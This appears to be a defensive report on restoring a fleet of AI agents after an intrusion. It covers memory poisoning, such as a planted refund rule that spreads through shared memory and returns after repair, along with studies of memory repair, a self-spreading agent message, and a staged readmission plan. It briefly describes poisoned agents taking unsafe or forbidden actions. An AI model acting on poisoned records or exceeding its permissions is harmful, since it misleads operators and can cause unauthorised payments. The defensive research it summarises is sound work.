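For this reason, an agent's refusal to do something harmful is weak evidence when the model itself is suspect. Matsuoka gives more weight to whether an outside control blocked the action and whether the system recovered without loss. Testers should therefore also send forbidden requests directly to the permission system, without waiting for the agent to attempt them.

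### How contamination returns

Suppose an intruder writes a false rule into one agent's memory that refunds to a certain account need no approval. The agent's weekly summary, which includes the rule, goes into a shared memory that 40 other agents read. The platform finds the rule, deletes it from the agent's memory and readmits the agent. The agent then picks up the rule again the next time it reads the shared summary.

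Marking the rule as withdrawn may not be enough. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five agent-memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one prohibited this. No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some failed to record it, one hid the "withdrawn" label from the application, and others returned the old policy even though the label was visible. Two systems returned both policies, ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and led agents to take the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

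The researchers also built a guard that checks records as an agent reads them. It withheld the old policy where the system exposed the label or where the two policies clearly conflicted. The study covered outdated company rules. An intruder's false record could be harder to catch because it may have no label and nothing to contradict it. The platform should therefore move contaminated records to where the agents can't access them and keep a copy as evidence.

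Removing bad records without losing good ones is also difficult. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench*, using 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Where the poisoning had worked, they asked the agent for a repair, using the same neutral request each time and without telling it the criteria for success. Only 56.1 per cent of the repairs dealt with the malicious content and kept every useful memory that the test required. At that rate, about 1,750 repairs would fail if all 4,000 agents had poisoned memories. The platform should do better, because its responders will know more about what to look for. But the choice of memory system changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points, so an operator should measure its own system's repair rate before an incident.

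*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent-memory operations, reports a smaller recovery test with 30 malicious entries. Its score has a useful feature, because it penalises contamination that comes back:

**score = harmonic mean of the shares of bad entries removed and useful memory kept × resistance to re-emergence**

A repair that removes 90 per cent of the bad entries and keeps 80 per cent of the useful memory scores about 0.85 if nothing comes back. With a resistance of one half, the score falls to 0.42. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero.

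Filters that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because a plausible false fact doesn't look suspicious. Recovery depended on records of where each entry came from and the ability to roll back to an earlier version. No automatic method could remove a malicious instruction from a genuine memory without destroying the memory too, so memorywire's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Thirty entries is a small sample, but the result suggests that the platform needs human reviewers as well as software.

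### Tracing what came from a bad record

Agents may also have derived other material from a bad record, such as summaries, saved procedures and cached plans. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, recommends isolating the affected material and recording what was derived from what before deleting anything. The operator should then report which derived items it repaired and tested, and which it could not reach.

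The survey describes the evidence for this kind of repair as sparse, and the experiments it covers test only parts of the process. One system, SafeEvolve, retired unsafe procedures, and agents did not retrieve them again in the tested runs, but the tests did not show that derived copies were gone. Another, MAPLE-Guard, checks records as they move between private and shared memory, and it cut attack success rates from 38.2 to 0.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent on another. This is good evidence that MAPLE-Guard blocks new contamination, but it does not repair what agents have already absorbed.

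To stop contamination from returning, Matsuoka recommends rebuilding memory from records of known origin and preventing restored agents from synchronising with contaminated ones. Matsuoka based this advice on analysis and did not test it experimentally. The closest test Matsuoka cites is AgentWorm, where isolating agents in a sandbox completely stopped a self-spreading message. None of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had that protection switched on. The test also concerned the initial spread, so it does not show whether the same isolation would protect a half-repaired fleet.

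The platform can still readmit agents in a cautious order. It should rebuild the shared memory first and keep it read-only while agents return. Readmitted agents should exchange messages only with each other. The platform should then search again for the removed records after agents restart or condense their memories, and after anyone restores a backup. The search has to catch paraphrases, because a summary rarely repeats the original text.

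### How little research covers recovery

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists 452 safeguards against those attacks and classifies only two (0.4 per cent) as recovery.

| Type of safeguard | Number |
|---|---|
| Prevention | 247 |
| Detection | 141 |
| Containment | 48 |
| Correction | 14 |
| Recovery | 2 |

The figure of two is easy to misread because the survey counts memory clean-up, rollback and replacing an agent as correction rather than recovery. Its recovery category covers revocation, logging, notifying others and response procedures. Together, the two categories contain 16 safeguards, or 3.5 per cent, which is the fairer figure for readmission.

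The researchers screened 186 sources, using a cutoff of July 2026, and kept 98. Two people classified the material independently, and a resolver settled their disagreements. The two had initially agreed on the type of safeguard in 69 per cent of the 165 cases they could compare. Their kappa score was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Classifying a few cases differently could therefore double or triple the count of two. The overall picture would hardly change, since even three times as many corrective and recovery safeguards would make up only about a tenth of the catalogue.

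The survey also included only sources that reported an attack, so it could have left out papers purely about recovery. It counts what researchers have written about, which may differ from what companies do.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and that none reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it required. The two memory-repair tests have begun to fill this gap. But the survey also found no benchmark for undoing an agent's work after the authority behind that work has lapsed. Mass revocation creates this problem because the stopped agents no longer have the access needed to reverse their own changes.

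### A staged return

The platform should first readmit tenants with complete logs, no sign of the intruder, work that is easy to reverse, and staff who have time to check it, rather than the largest tenants or those that complain most. This first group needs at least one tenant for each configuration, or some configurations will not get a real trial until a later stage. Choosing 25 tenants gives about 170 agents.

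| Stage | Who returns | What the agents may do | Approval expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 25 tenants | Read records and draft actions, which staff carry out | 24 hours |
| Limited writing | The same 25, then 125 more after a read-only day of their own | Make refunds up to $50, with a person approving anything larger | 72 hours |
| Full access | The first 150 tenants, then the other 450 after both earlier stages | Use their normal permissions | 30 days, then routine review |

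Anthropic's restart also brought lower-risk work back first. Read-only access limits the damage agents can do while producing evidence that tests can't provide. At 50 tasks each, the first 170 agents complete 8,500 real tasks a day. If staff would notice any failure, one day without one puts the failure rate on read-only work below about 0.035 per cent. Write access needs its own stage because read-only work doesn't show how the agents behave once they can send money. Dehghantanha recommends requiring human approval for payments, outside e-mails, deletions and changes to permissions, and reducing an agent's independence if it exceeds a set rate of actions.

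Forgetting to review an agent is less dangerous if approvals expire. The token service issues new tokens only to agents with a current approval, so an agent whose approval has lapsed stops when its last token runs out. But a reviewer's absence can then interrupt a customer's service, so the platform needs a deputy reviewer and a warning several hours before each approval expires.

An evaluator who took no part in the repairs should sign the test results, and the incident commander should sign each move to a new stage. The tenant's administrator signs for the permissions in that tenant. Revoking again should take only one person, under conditions that everyone has agreed beforehand:

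- If an agent attempts a forbidden action, stop it and pause its configuration.
- If a removed record reappears, stop every agent that reads the same memory.
- If someone uses an old credential, stop the tenant's agents and search again for planted credentials.
- If a part's fingerprint changes without approval, stop every agent that uses the part.

A fault in one configuration would then stop about 160 agents. The other 3,840 could keep working unless their configurations also contain the faulty part.

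### New identities or old ones

The platform also has to decide whether a returning agent keeps its old identity. Restoring the old identity with new credentials is quick, and the customer's access rules keep working. But any role or permission the intruder added to that identity comes back too, unless someone compares the identity with a record from before the intrusion.

A new identity starts without those additions. Once the platform has disabled the old one, any attempt to sign in with it is a useful warning sign. The main drawback is the work for customers. If each of the 600 administrators needs 15 minutes to approve the new identities, that takes 150 hours in total, and agents stay off wherever nobody does it, as some ConnectWise customers found with their backups. Administrators in a hurry may also copy all the old permissions across, including those the intruder added.

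Giving agents new identities is worth the effort if the intruder had administrator access or the old permission records are unreliable. If the intruder only stole tokens, restoring the old identities is usually enough. In either case, the agent's memory needs to be checked separately.

### Customers who cannot wait

Each tenant's agents handle about 333 tasks a day on average. At six minutes a task, doing them all by hand would take 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in a working day. Few small companies have four people to spare. If only a tenth of the tasks are urgent, one person can do those in about three and a half hours. Each tenant therefore needs a list, written before any incident, of which tasks can't wait, who will do them and how those people will get into the systems they need without the agent.

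For customers who need more than that, the platform can offer a temporary agent that uses a tested and approved configuration, with an empty memory, read-only access and no ability to message other agents. It can be ready once the configuration tests are finished, well before anyone has checked the customer's own agents. It will be less useful because it has no record of the customer's past cases, but it can still look up an order or draft a reply.

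Staff in the 12 hospitals should keep seeing every alarm while a returning agent only suggests which to handle first. A hospital may reasonably accept more inconvenience than other customers to get its agents back early, but it shouldn't be able to skip the memory checks, because a contaminated agent could harm its patients or pass bad data to other tenants. DigiCert's experience suggests that the platform should publish its criteria for early return before an incident, or hundreds of customers will ask for early return at once.

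An agent that returns with its memory from before the outage may repeat work that staff did by hand in the meantime. If staff paid 30 refunds, for example, the agent may pay them all again. Staff need to log each task they complete, and the platform should load that log and check it against the customer's records before the agent gets write access.
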